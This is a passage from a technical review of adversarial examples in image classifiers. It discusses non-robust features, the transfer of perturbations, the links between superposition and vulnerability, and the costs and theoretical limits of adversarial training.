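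Nakkiran's main contribution was a way to make perturbations that fail this test. He trained ten extra networks of the same design on CIFAR-10. At each step, he moved the image towards the wrong class for the network under attack and towards the correct class for the other ten. With an L∞ budget of 8/255, this search fooled its target 98.6% of the time. The resulting images produced the same wrong answer in a new network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary projected gradient descent. When Nakkiran repeated the relabelling experiment with these images, the new network was correct on 2.5% of the test set and predicted the shifted labels on 75.9%.

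He also built a dataset without non-robust features. Each image is entirely black or entirely white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the images have the wrong label. A simple classifier is robust to any L∞ perturbation of up to 0.9. When a deep network was trained on 10,000 such images until it had memorised the wrong labels, perturbations of up to 0.01 changed its prediction on almost every test image. After one pass through the data, before it had memorised those labels, the network was still robust.

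Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that fixing a network's flaws would not remove all of its vulnerability, because some of it comes from patterns that help the network classify. They said they had never meant that all adversarial examples come from useful features, or that the dataset is solely responsible. They also took Nakkiran's result as support. His perturbations did not transfer to other networks, and a new network could not learn anything from them, which is what Engstrom and colleagues would expect if transfer depends on shared features.

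A weaker part of their answer is the argument that the next-class network's preference for hidden patterns over visible animals (43.7% against 16.2%) shows how strong those patterns are. Nakkiran's runs with ordinary projected gradient descent gave the opposite preference at an L∞ budget of 8/255. The new network was correct on 23.7% of test images and followed the shifted labels on 40.4%. With an L2 budget of 2.5, the figures were 33.2% and 27.3%, which favours the hidden patterns again. The hidden patterns are learnable in all these runs, but whether they outweigh the visible object depends on how the perturbations are made.

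A third commenter, Eric Wallace, suggested that perturbations might not be essential. He trained networks on another network's mistakes, or on its predictions for images from an unrelated dataset, and these networks also learned to classify real test images. The relabelled images could similarly be passing on what the first network had learned, since it classifies each of them as its new label. But the first network also classifies Nakkiran's images as their new labels, and a new network trained on those images learned nothing useful. Labels that match the first network's predictions are therefore not enough, so the content of the perturbation must matter.

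### How many perturbations use features

Crawford and colleagues tried to measure how often each kind of perturbation occurs. They first confirmed the earlier results on CIFAR-10, with accuracies of 62.0% for random labels and 33.4% for next-class labels. Perturbations made by Nakkiran's method gave 11.3% and 7.8%. When the researchers flipped, cropped, slightly rotated or recoloured the perturbed images, 95.1% of the ordinary ones kept their wrong label, while 85.7% of those made by Nakkiran's method went back to the correct one.

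For each successful perturbation, they then compared the answers that four separately trained copies of the network gave before and after the change. A score of 1 meant that the copies' answers moved as far as they would between two real images of the two classes. Crawford and colleagues treated a score near 0 as a sign of an "adversarial bug", a flaw of the one network under attack. The share of successful perturbations that scored below 0.1 fell steeply as the budget grew:

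| L∞ budget | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | not given |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | not given |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 32/255 | not given | 3.5% |

Within the standard CIFAR-10 limit on perturbation size, a normal search against an ordinary network almost always finds perturbations that affect the other copies too. This does not show that the perturbations use a feature of the data, because all the copies have the same architecture and training method and could share a flaw that comes from those. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes one possible source of such a flaw, interference between features that a network packs into too few dimensions.

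The relabelling result also appears in medical images. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on five sets of small medical images, including tissue slides, chest X-rays and ultrasound scans, with an L∞ budget of 4/255. All five new networks did well above chance. Accuracy, averaged over classes, was 59.24% on the tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on the pneumonia X-rays, where guessing gives 50%. Mouton and colleagues conclude that the networks must have used non-robust features alone. But they chose the labels at random, so Goh's leakage could account for part of these figures. A next-class version of the experiment would show how much.

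### Whether other ways of learning find them useful

All these experiments train networks to predict labels. Li, Wang and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) that a truly useful feature should also help under other kinds of training. They rebuilt CIFAR-10 twice by the method described above, once from a robust network's activations and once from an ordinary network's. On each version they trained three kinds of network that learn from images without labels. One learns to recognise two altered copies of an image as the same, one fills in hidden patches, and one removes added noise. They then trained a linear classifier on top of each network and tested it on real images.

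They divided each accuracy by the same method's accuracy with the original images, and took the worst result across these three methods and ordinary supervised training. The robust version scored 0.791, so every method kept at least 79% of its usual accuracy. The non-robust version scored 0.307. With ordinary supervised training alone, Ilyas and colleagues' figures for the two versions had been almost equal, at 0.854 and 0.823. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning rather than real features.

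This result has a simpler explanation. To a method that doesn't use labels, an image in the non-robust set is mostly the random photograph that the rebuilding started from, with a faint pattern on top. A network trained to fill in hidden patches, for instance, is rewarded for getting large areas of colour right. A pattern of tiny amplitude adds almost nothing to that score, so training does little to make the network represent it. Li and colleagues therefore give good evidence that non-robust features matter less to networks trained in other ways, but their result is compatible with the patterns being present in natural images and predicting the labels there, which is all that Ilyas and colleagues' definition requires.

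### Fine texture and high frequencies

Researchers have looked for these patterns in an image's spatial frequencies. Low frequencies describe gradual changes, such as a sky that darkens towards the top, and high frequencies describe fine texture and sharp edges. In 2019, Yin and colleagues removed all but the high frequencies from ImageNet photographs, which left images that look uniformly grey to people. A network trained and tested on these images still chose the right class out of 1,000 for half of them.

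They also added single wave patterns of different frequencies to test images. Ordinary networks withstood low-frequency waves but not medium- or high-frequency ones. Adversarial training improved resistance to medium and high frequencies but reduced it for low ones. On images with artificial fog, which mainly alters low frequencies, adversarial training cut accuracy from 85.7% to 55.3%. The networks also respond badly to gradual, easily visible changes, so "non-robust" can't simply mean "high-frequency".

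In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked whether high-frequency patterns can also mislead a network on unmodified photographs. They compared an ordinary and an adversarially trained network on 50,000 ImageNet test images. Only the ordinary network classified 5,002 of the images correctly, and only the adversarially trained network classified another 2,140 correctly. Removing high frequencies from the images reduced the ordinary network's accuracy on the first group from 100% to 23.7%. A milder filter raised its accuracy on the second group from 0% to 31.8%.

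Part of this comes from how Zhang and colleagues selected the images. They grouped the images by the network's answers, so any change to them could only lower the first score and raise the second. Their cropping test also suggests a selection effect. Trimming 2% from the edges took about a third of the images out of the second group, but almost as many new ones joined it, as expected if many images lie close to the boundary and small changes move them across it in both directions.

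Their most informative test transplanted the high frequencies of a misclassified image onto a correctly classified one. The combined image received the first image's wrong label only 0.17% of the time. Fine texture that misleads a network in one image rarely causes the same error in another, so its effect must depend on how it lines up with the rest of the image.

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) hypothesise in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* that many non-robust features respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than to unrelated artefacts of the dataset. Such a part would be predictive in its usual place and small enough for a slight change to imitate.

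### How people respond to the same patterns

If some of these patterns are parts of recognisable things, people might be slightly sensitive to them too. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested whether perturbations generated with neural networks also affect people who see the images only briefly. People's choices shifted towards the perturbation's target class when the correct class was not among the available answers. In another condition, the correct class was available, and the perturbations raised the rate of wrong answers.

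Any added pattern makes a briefly seen picture harder to recognise, so the experiment included a control that flipped the same perturbation. The flipped pattern has the same strength and texture but no longer lines up with the image. It impaired recognition less than the original, which suggests that people were responding to the pattern's content.

Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) used a more sensitive question and found that adversarial perturbations do influence people. They showed people two perturbed versions of one photograph and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat, when neither showed a cat. People chose the version perturbed towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 levels out of 255. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018) asked people to guess what label a machine had given to an adversarial image, and they did better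 than chance across eight experiments. This result is easier to explain without shared perception, since a person can reason about which label a strange pattern most resembles.

These biases are small compared with the effect of the same kind of perturbation on a network. People who choose the more cat-like of two vases still see vases, whereas an ordinary CIFAR-10 network loses all its accuracy under adversarial perturbations of up to 8/255. Most likely, people register some of the same patterns but give them very little weight compared with shape and context.

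### The missing experiment on sound

The relabelling experiment appears not to have been tried on speech or other sound, though a speech version would be simple to design. Researchers could perturb recordings of single words until a recogniser outputs a different word, label each recording with that word, train a second recogniser on them, and test it on unperturbed speech. If it learned to recognise the words in it, speech would contain predictive patterns that listeners do not use.

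The closest evidence comes from *Robustifying automatic speech recognition by extracting slowly varying features* (2021), which trained recognisers on speech after removing its rapidly varying parts. With a low-pass filter, the recogniser was considerably harder to attack and performed about as well on clean recordings as an unfiltered one, whose word error rate was 0.79%. Stronger filtering made it even harder to attack but caused more errors on clean speech, and larger perturbations restored much of the attack's success. The extra errors are what one would expect if the discarded detail helped recognition. But filtering also removes detail that listeners use, so the errors could come from losing non-robust features, ordinary speech sounds or both.

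## Features that share directions inside the network

Separately trained networks may fail on the same perturbations because they learned the same patterns from the data, as Ilyas and colleagues argued. They may also share a weakness in how they store what they learn. Many interpretability researchers think that a layer represents far more features than it has dimensions. If so, the directions that represent those features must overlap, and a perturbation can use the overlaps to make a network respond to a feature that isn't in the input.

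### More features than dimensions

For each input, a layer produces a list of numbers called *activations*, which form a vector h with one dimension per number. In this line of research, a *feature* is a property of the input, such as "contains fur" or "is in French", that the network represents as a direction in that space. (Ilyas and colleagues used the word for any function that turns an input into a number.) If feature i has a direction vᵢ of length 1 and is present with strength aᵢ, the activations are roughly

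h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_M v_M.

A later layer reads feature j by taking the dot product of h with vⱼ, which gives

vⱼ · h = aⱼ + (the sum of aᵢ(vᵢ · vⱼ) over all the other features i).

The first term is the feature's true strength, and the sum is *interference* from the other features. Each vᵢ · vⱼ is the cosine of the angle between two directions, so two features avoid interfering with each other only if their directions are perpendicular.

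A layer with d dimensions has room for only d perpendicular directions, and networks often need more. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026, revised from a 2025 version) gives two examples. ResNet-18 uses 512 dimensions to compute 1,000 ImageNet class scores. Llama 3 8B, a language model, uses 4,096 dimensions to choose among more than 128,000 pieces of text.

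A network can represent more features than it has dimensions, which is called *superposition*. This works because features are sparse, meaning that any one photograph contains few of the things the network can recognise, and because spaces with many dimensions have many directions that are almost perpendicular. Interference between features on an ordinary input is therefore a sum of a few small terms, which the network can remove by adding a negative constant (a *bias*) and setting anything below zero to zero.

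Suppose a layer has 400 dimensions, and its direction for "dog" has a cosine of +0.05 or −0.05 with each of 1,000 other features, which is typical of random directions in 400 dimensions. A photograph of a vase activates ten of these features at strength 1. Their contributions to "dog" have mixed signs and add up to about 0.05 × √10, or 0.16. The network subtracts 0.3 from the total, so "dog" stays off. Now a perturbation shifts all 1,000 features by 0.02, up where the overlap with "dog" is positive and down where it is negative. The contributions from these shifts all have the same sign and add up to 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 1.0, as much as an actual dog would contribute at strength 1. Shifts with random signs would typically add up to 0.03.

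The combined effect is the same sum as in the linear explanation, with feature strengths in place of pixel values and overlaps in place of the gradient. Each feature changes only slightly, but together the changes move the activations as far along the "dog" direction as a dog would. These false activations also feed into the next layer, where they can cause more interference.

### The toy models of 2022

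Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, studied superposition in networks so small that they could choose the features themselves. The input x is a list of features, each of which is zero with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A matrix W compresses the list into fewer dimensions, and the network tries to rebuild it as

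x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

When every feature is always present, the network does best if the features' directions don't overlap. As the features become sparser, it fits in more of them, in regular geometric arrangements.

The paper also reported that the network became more vulnerable to adversarial examples as it stored more *features per dimension*. This measure is the sum of the squared entries of W divided by the number of dimensions. A learned feature gets a column of W with a length of about 1, and an ignored one gets a column with a length close to 0, so the sum is roughly the number of learned features. If the sum is 50 in a layer with 20 dimensions, the network stores about 2.5 features per dimension.

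### Changing superposition and changing robustness

Such a link does not show which of the two causes the other. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, by Liv Gorton and Owen Lewis of the interpretability company Goodfire, tested for causation both ways in networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions.

To test whether superposition affects robustness, they trained 30 networks on data in which the share of features present ranged from 100% down to 10%. Sparser data produced more superposition, as in the 2022 paper. They then perturbed each input in the direction that most increased the reconstruction error, using a perturbation with 10% of the average input's L2 norm, and compared the damage with that in a network without superposition. Vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension. When they repeated the 2022 paper's test, which calculates the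 most effective perturbation from the weights, the correlation between vulnerability and features per dimension was about 0.99.

The one exception was a sharp dip in vulnerability where features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. In such a pair, an active feature makes the other's reading negative, and the ReLU sets it to zero. Each feature also overlaps with only one other, so a perturbation can exploit interference from only that one feature, which may explain the dip.

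Varying sparsity is an imperfect test because it also changes the test inputs. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should hide the effect rather than create it, since sparser inputs activate fewer ReLUs that could pass on a perturbation. The argument is plausible, but the experiment did not hold the inputs fixed.

To test the reverse direction, the researchers trained new networks on an equal mix of clean and perturbed inputs. At any given sparsity, adversarial training lowered both vulnerability and the number of features per dimension, and it roughly halved the average overlap term in WᵀW. This shows that training for robustness can reduce superposition, but not that the reduction made the networks robust. The adversarially trained networks were often more robust than others with the same number of features per dimension, so that number alone does not determine how vulnerable a network is.

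### Problems with the measure

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) points out that features per dimension, a measure of superposition, depends on the scale of the weights. Doubling every weight quadruples it. In a ReLU classifier without biases, the measured superposition could therefore be four times higher without any change in the network's answers.

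This problem mostly doesn't affect the toy models, because they use the same matrix W to compress and rebuild the input, and the output has to match the input, which fixes the scale of W. But adversarial training changes the training objective. Shrinking the weights makes a network less sensitive to perturbations, and it also lowers both features per dimension and the overlap terms in WᵀW, even if the angles between the columns of W stay the same. If each column shrank to 0.9 of its length, both quantities would fall by 19%.

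Gorton and Lewis found that adversarially trained networks kept very similar arrangements of features, which is what would happen if the weights simply shrank. Shrinkage probably explains only part of the drop in overlap, because halving the overlap by shrinkage alone would spoil the reconstruction of clean inputs, which made up half of the training. Comparing the angles between feature directions, which do not depend on scale, would distinguish a real reduction in overlap from smaller weights.

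### Looking for superposition in ResNet-18

Nobody knows the full list of features in a real network, so Gorton and Lewis used *sparse autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that learns a long list of directions, here eight times as many as the layer has dimensions, and rebuilds each activation vector from only a few of them. They trained these on four stages of four ImageNet-trained ResNet-18s, one ordinary and three that other researchers had adversarially trained at L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 5. With the same number of directions allowed per input (8, 16 or 32), reconstruction error was lower for the more robust networks.

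They treat this error as a stand-in for superposition, since overlapping features should be harder to separate, and write that they have no hypothesis for what else could lower it. Having fewer features active at once could also lower it. Suppose a layer's features are all perpendicular and eight equally strong ones are active on each input. An autoencoder limited to eight directions per input can rebuild the activations perfectly. If 16 are active, it misses half of the signal, even though the features still don't overlap. Adversarial training pushes networks to ignore fine patterns, so it could plausibly reduce the number of active features without changing how they overlap.

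In the last stage, a clean image activated an average of 126 features learned by the same autoencoders, and an image perturbed by projected gradient descent activated 351. This fits the idea that perturbations work through many interfering features. However, single-step perturbations activated only 128, and an autoencoder trained on ordinary activations may use more directions because perturbed activations differ from its training data.

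The ResNet-18 experiment can show only that robustness affects superposition, because the researchers could not change superposition in a real network and then measure robustness. Bereska and colleagues found that robustness can either increase or decrease superposition. To measure superposition, they calculated each learned feature's share of the total activation and converted the shares into an effective number of features, using the exponential of their entropy. A hundred features with equal shares count as 100, but if one feature dominates, they count as little more than one. They then divided the effective number by the number of neurons. On toy models with known features, the resulting measure had a correlation of 0.94 with the true value.

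They then adversarially trained networks of many sizes on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. If superposition were the cause of vulnerability, the effective number of features should have fallen in every case. It fell by up to 60% with ten classes but rose to as much as double with two. It also fell in narrow networks and rose in wide ones. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, it fell by up to half in the early layers and rose as much as fourfold in the late layers.

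These results show that robust networks do not always hold fewer features. They are weaker evidence against the interference account than they appear, because each count is relative to the same network without adversarial training. A layer that goes from 0.2 features per neuron to 0.4 has doubled its features but can still keep them all perpendicular. The measure also does not capture how features overlap. ImageNet's 1,000 classes should strain ResNet-18's capacity, so the drop that Gorton and Lewis inferred for that network fits the pattern Bereska and colleagues found.

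### Predicting the perturbation

Stevinson and colleagues built a task in which they could calculate in advance both the best perturbation and the right answer after a perturbation. Each input lists the evidence for k classes, and the right answer is the class with the most evidence. A linear network compresses the evidence into m dimensions and then computes a score for each class.

A network that represents four classes in two dimensions might give them directions pointing right, up, left and down. The score of class 1 is then its own evidence minus that of class 3, and the score of class 2 is its evidence minus that of class 4. If the evidence is 1.0, 0.8, 0 and 0, the network correctly answers class 1. If a perturbation then takes 0.07 from class 1 and adds 0.07 to both class 2 and class 3, the evidence becomes 0.93, 0.87, 0.07 and 0. Class 1 is still the correct answer, but its score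 is 0.86 and that of class 2 is 0.87. The network answers class 2 because the added evidence for class 3, an unrelated class, lowered the score of class 1. With four dimensions, each class could have its own direction, and the network would have answered correctly.

In general, the L2 perturbation that moves the network most effectively from class s to class t changes each input number in proportion to the dot product of that number's direction with w_t − w_s, where w_s and w_t are the directions the network uses to compute the two classes' scores. The group compared the perturbations given by this formula with those found by projected gradient descent, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two perturbations point the same way. The average cosine was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, compared with 0.00 for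 random directions.

The match is impressive but is weak evidence about superposition. The formula is the gradient of the gap between two scores, and in a linear network that gradient is the same everywhere, so a search that follows gradients has to end up close to it. An independent replication posted in 2026 illustrates this. Its cosines were 1.00 in all three cases, probably because the search ran on to the best perturbation instead of stopping at the first wrong answer. The searches also matched the formula when the network had a dimension for every class, but there they failed to change the answer. As a stricter baseline, the replication used random perturbations that happened to succeed. Their cosines with the formula were 0.64, 0.43 and 0.21, so some of the alignment comes from counting only successes.

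The stronger evidence is what happens when the amount of superposition changes. With as many dimensions as classes, Stevinson and colleagues found no adversarial examples in 1,000 attempts, because any change that altered the network's answer also altered the right one. Robust accuracy fell steadily as they added classes without adding dimensions. The replication found the same trend, though many of its figures differ:

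| Classes per dimension | Stevinson and colleagues, 2 dimensions | Replication, 2 dimensions | Stevinson and colleagues, 5 dimensions | Replication, 5 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 100% | 92.0% | 97.3% |
| 2 | 75.8% | 79.5% | 87.2% | 70.5% |
| 3 | 31.0% | 50.4% | 59.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 11.1% | 18.7% | 33.5% | 30.1% |

The replicators attribute their higher figures in two dimensions to longer training (20,000 steps instead of 5,000). In five dimensions, most of their figures are lower because they ran a stronger search, with random starting points and five restarts. The paper describes that search, but the released code does not include it.

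More classes also make a task harder, which could lower robust accuracy without any superposition. This does not appear to be the main cause, because robust accuracy in the replication was 18.7% with eight classes in two dimensions and 70.5% with ten classes in five dimensions. Unlike in the sparsity experiment, the researchers directly changed how much room the classes had, so the toy results show that superposition can cause vulnerability.

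### Why two toy networks share a weakness

The most effective perturbation depends only on the angles between feature directions. Two networks whose feature directions differ only by a rotation are therefore vulnerable to exactly the same perturbations, even if their weights are very different.

Stevinson and colleagues tested whether the data can make separately trained networks arrange their feature directions in the same way. They trained toy networks from different random starting weights on three kinds of data and measured how often a perturbation made for one network fooled another. When evidence for each class appeared independently, the arrangements varied and 5% of perturbations transferred. When classes came in pairs that appeared together, 33% transferred. When the classes formed a ring in which neighbours tended to appear together, the networks arranged their directions in nearly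 the same way and 98% transferred.

The replication confirmed the trend, with different magnitudes for the paired and ring data, but its results conflicted with the original account of how the arrangements form. The original paper proposes that features which often appear together move apart to avoid interfering, and in its paired networks the partners became perpendicular. In the replication, partners stayed roughly perpendicular only if the layer had room, and collapsed onto a shared direction when it was too narrow.

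### A bottleneck in an image classifier

Toy networks receive their features as inputs, whereas an image network computes its features from pixels through many non-linear layers. To test a more realistic case, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, a widely used kind of image network, with a narrow layer just before the class scores. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, this layer had 2, 3, 5 or 10 dimensions. The features in this layer have known labels because each class has its own direction.

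One experiment compared two lists of numbers for each successful perturbation. The first list gives how much the perturbation raises or lowers each class's score, calculated from the input gradients. The second gives the changes predicted from the overlaps between class directions. The comparison left out the original class and the new one, because they would match trivially. In one example, a perturbation that changed the model's classification from truck to car also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the one for "horse", as the overlaps predicted.

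| Dimensions for 10 classes | Average overlap between classes | Correlation of the two lists | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under perturbations of 2/255 | Accuracy on blurred, noisy and other corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% | 50.2% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% | 66.5% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% | 74.8% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% | 77.2% |

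The correlation was highest where the classes overlapped most. The same trend appeared in ResNet-50, whose clean accuracy stayed above 94% throughout, and in MLP-Mixer, a third type of image network. It also appeared without an inserted layer when the group trained vision transformers with stronger weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. The number of dimensions the networks used fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

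Part of this trend follows from the geometry of a narrow layer. Each class score is a dot product with the layer's activations, so in a two-dimensional layer, changes in two numbers determine the changes in all ten scores. Any perturbation that moves an image from the truck region to the car region must therefore change the other classes' scores in roughly the predicted way. With ten dimensions, a perturbation can reach the car region in more ways, so the prediction becomes less reliable.

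Increasing the number of dimensions from two to ten cut the average overlap to a fifth, but accuracy under attack rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. As a share of clean accuracy, it fell from 20% to 15%. Stevinson and colleagues read these figures as evidence that vulnerability is not just a result of lower capacity, because accuracy on corrupted images rose with the number of dimensions and accuracy under attack barely did. But the figures also show that removing most of the overlap in the last layer did little to improve robustness. The overlaps predict how a perturbation affects the other classes, but not whether a small perturbation will succeed.

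Superposition could still be important despite this result. Accuracy was already close to its lowest possible value in every network, so smaller perturbation budgets might reveal a difference. The inserted layer also affects only the final step, and the earlier layers, which the experiment did not change, may contain many overlapping features. Testing those layers would require a way to limit superposition throughout a network without otherwise weakening it. Bereska and colleagues suggest trying architectures designed to discourage superposition and then measuring robustness.

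Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. Earlier examples support the view that it is not necessary. In Ilyas and colleagues' two-class example, the two features are perpendicular and each has its own dimension, yet the most accurate classifier is easy to fool. Gao and colleagues' compression theorems also give examples of fragile linear networks with no more classes than input dimensions.

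Shared geometry may also matter less in more accurate networks. When the group adapted a vision transformer pretrained on 14 million images to CIFAR-10, its accuracy was close to 100% and its class directions were almost evenly spaced, in an order that changed at random between training runs. The networks trained only on CIFAR-10 had converged on similar arrangements because they confused the same pairs of classes, such as cats and dogs. If perturbations transfer because networks share these overlaps, perturbations made in the last layer of one adapted network should transfer poorly to another.

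## What adversarial training changes and what it costs

Adversarial training has held up better than any other defence against stronger searches for adversarial examples. It also provides a test of the explanations for these examples, which should predict how a network changes when it becomes harder to fool and explain why the change has such large drawbacks.

### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the training examples low. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss on each example with the highest loss that any allowed perturbation could cause:

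min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where y is the correct label and E is again the average over the data. The inner maximum is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimum is training against that attack. If the maximum is low enough for an image, no perturbation within the budget changes the network's answer. Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a large network, so the group estimated it with PGD. On CIFAR-10, one training step worked like this:

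1. Take a batch of images with their labels.
2. Hold the weights fixed and perturb each image with seven PGD steps of 2/255, starting from a random point within the budget of 8/255.
3. Compute how the loss on the perturbed images, with their original labels, changes with each weight.
4. Move the weights slightly in the direction that lowers this loss, then go on to the next batch.

Step 3 treats the perturbation as fixed, even though changing the weights also changes which perturbation is worst. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, justifies this when the loss is smooth and the maximum is exact. ReLU networks attacked with an approximate search meet neither condition, but the loss under attack still fell steadily during training.

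Adversarial training needs a strong search for perturbations and a large network. When Mądry and colleagues trained on single-step perturbations with a large budget, the networks adapted to that narrow set and had no resistance to PGD. The network has to be large because a robust boundary must separate the boxes of allowed perturbations around the training points, which takes a more complicated surface than separating the points alone. Small networks trained against PGD gave every image the same label, although they classified accurately after ordinary training.

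Step 2 takes most of the compute. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) put a training step with a ten-step search at nine times the compute of an ordinary one. A rough count gives a similar figure. Suppose a forward pass, a backward pass to the input, and computing the gradients for the weights each take one unit, so that an ordinary step takes three. Ten PGD steps take 20 units, and the weight update takes six because the usual loss function compares the clean and perturbed versions of each image. The total is 26 units, about 8.7 times an ordinary step.

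### Where robust accuracy stands

In 2020, strong searches for adversarial examples reduced the Mądry network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 44.04%, which now looks weak. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench with ordinary ones in July 2026. The newest entry dated from 2024, so the ranking's records are about two years old.

*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) set those records without further training. It took the best adversarially trained networks and added an operation before each activation function that replaces any value close to its training-set average with that average. This raised robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28% on CIFAR-10 and from 59.56% to 62.12% on ImageNet. But inside the replaced range the output no longer depends on the input, so the gradient is zero, which can mislead a gradient-based search for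 adversarial examples. AutoAttack's gradient-free component gives some protection against this, but a better check would use Athalye and colleagues' remedy for operations with no useful gradient. Without that check, the gain of roughly two points is less certain than the rest of the robust accuracy.

For ImageNet, *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports a higher figure that is not in the ranking, 71.0% for a network with a billion parameters.

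| Test and L∞ budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Best ordinary network, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Amini and colleagues | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Amini and colleagues | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Amini and colleagues | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.0% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Wang and colleagues | 83.9% | 71.0% | 91.0% |

The last column overstates how much accuracy networks lose by being made robust, because the best ordinary networks also have better designs. Bunzel compared robust networks with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design and found an average loss of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. People are still much more robust than the networks. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that people would correctly label about 90% of the CIFAR-10 images in their test, against 74% for the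 network.

### More data

One proposed reason for the gap is a shortage of training examples. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), analysed two classes of points centred on θ* and −θ*. Each of the d coordinates of θ* is about +1 or −1, and every point has random noise of standard deviation σ on each coordinate. A simple classifier flips the sign of the training examples from the second class, averages all the examples into a weight vector w, and classifies a new point x by the sign of w·x.

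With d = 3,072 coordinates and noise of σ = 3.7, this classifier makes about one mistake in 10,000 after training on a single example, because it combines weak evidence from thousands of coordinates. If a perturbation can shift every coordinate by 0.5, half the distance from the class centre to the midpoint, the classifier is wrong about 98% of the time. Each weight is a true value of ±1 plus noise of 3.7, and the perturbation's effect grows with the size of each weight, including the part due to noise. Averaging ten examples cuts the noise in the weights to 1.2, and the classifier then withstands almost every such perturbation.

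In general, the noise in the weights gives the attacker about εσd/√n, where n is the number of examples, while the signal contributes d. So n must grow with ε²σ². One example is enough for ordinary accuracy as long as σ is below roughly the fourth root of d. When σ is near that limit, a robust classifier needs about ε²√d examples, and Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning method can do much better. They also found that the extra examples are unnecessary when every coordinate is close to +1 or −1, as with the ink and blank paper of MNIST digits, because each coordinate can be rounded first.

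### Less accuracy

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which more data would not remove the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. The label y is +1 or −1. One input number is strong, equalling y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. The others are weak, each with a mean of ηy and a standard deviation of 1. With 3,072 weak numbers and η = 0.054, their average has the right sign 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who can change each input number by up to 2η, or 0.108 (an L∞ budget), can shift the mean of the weak numbers from ηy to −ηy, so that their average has the wrong sign 99.9% of the time. The same attack barely changes the strong number, so a classifier that uses only that number is right 95% of the time with or without an attack.

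Now suppose a classifier is right 99% of the time on clean data. The strong number is misleading in 5% of cases, so the classifier must follow the weak numbers in at least four-fifths of those. In the other 95%, an attacker can make the weak numbers contradict the strong one, and the altered inputs look exactly like natural contradictions. The classifier follows the weak numbers just as often, so it gets at most a fifth of that 95% right, or 19% of all cases. In general, a classifier with a clean error rate of δ has a robust accuracy of at most δp/(1 − p), where p is the probability that the strong number is right.

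The conflict disappears if the strong number is always right. People label clear photographs almost without error, and small perturbations rarely change their minds, so photographs probably do contain such reliable cues. If so, networks lose accuracy because they have not yet learned to use those cues well enough. As the example suggests, the loss is smallest when the budget is smallest. For an L2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, Bunzel found an average loss of 3.5 points compared with ordinary networks of a similar design.

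### Smoothness and the number of parameters

Mądry and colleagues' small networks failed, which suggests that network size also limits robustness. Bubeck and Sellke proved a theorem about this limit in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021). Suppose n training examples in d dimensions have partly random labels, and a network with p parameters fits them closely enough to match some of the randomness. If the inputs have a length of about 1, the steepest slope of the network's output, called its *Lipschitz constant*, must be at least about √(nd/p).

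The bound follows from concentration of measure, which also limits classifiers on a sphere. When the input dimension d is large, a function with a maximum slope of S is nearly constant over almost all inputs, so the chance that it matches n random labels is about e^(−nd/S²). A network with p parameters can represent roughly e^p meaningfully different functions, so one of them is likely to match only if p is at least nd/S². The slope S must therefore be at least about √(nd/p).

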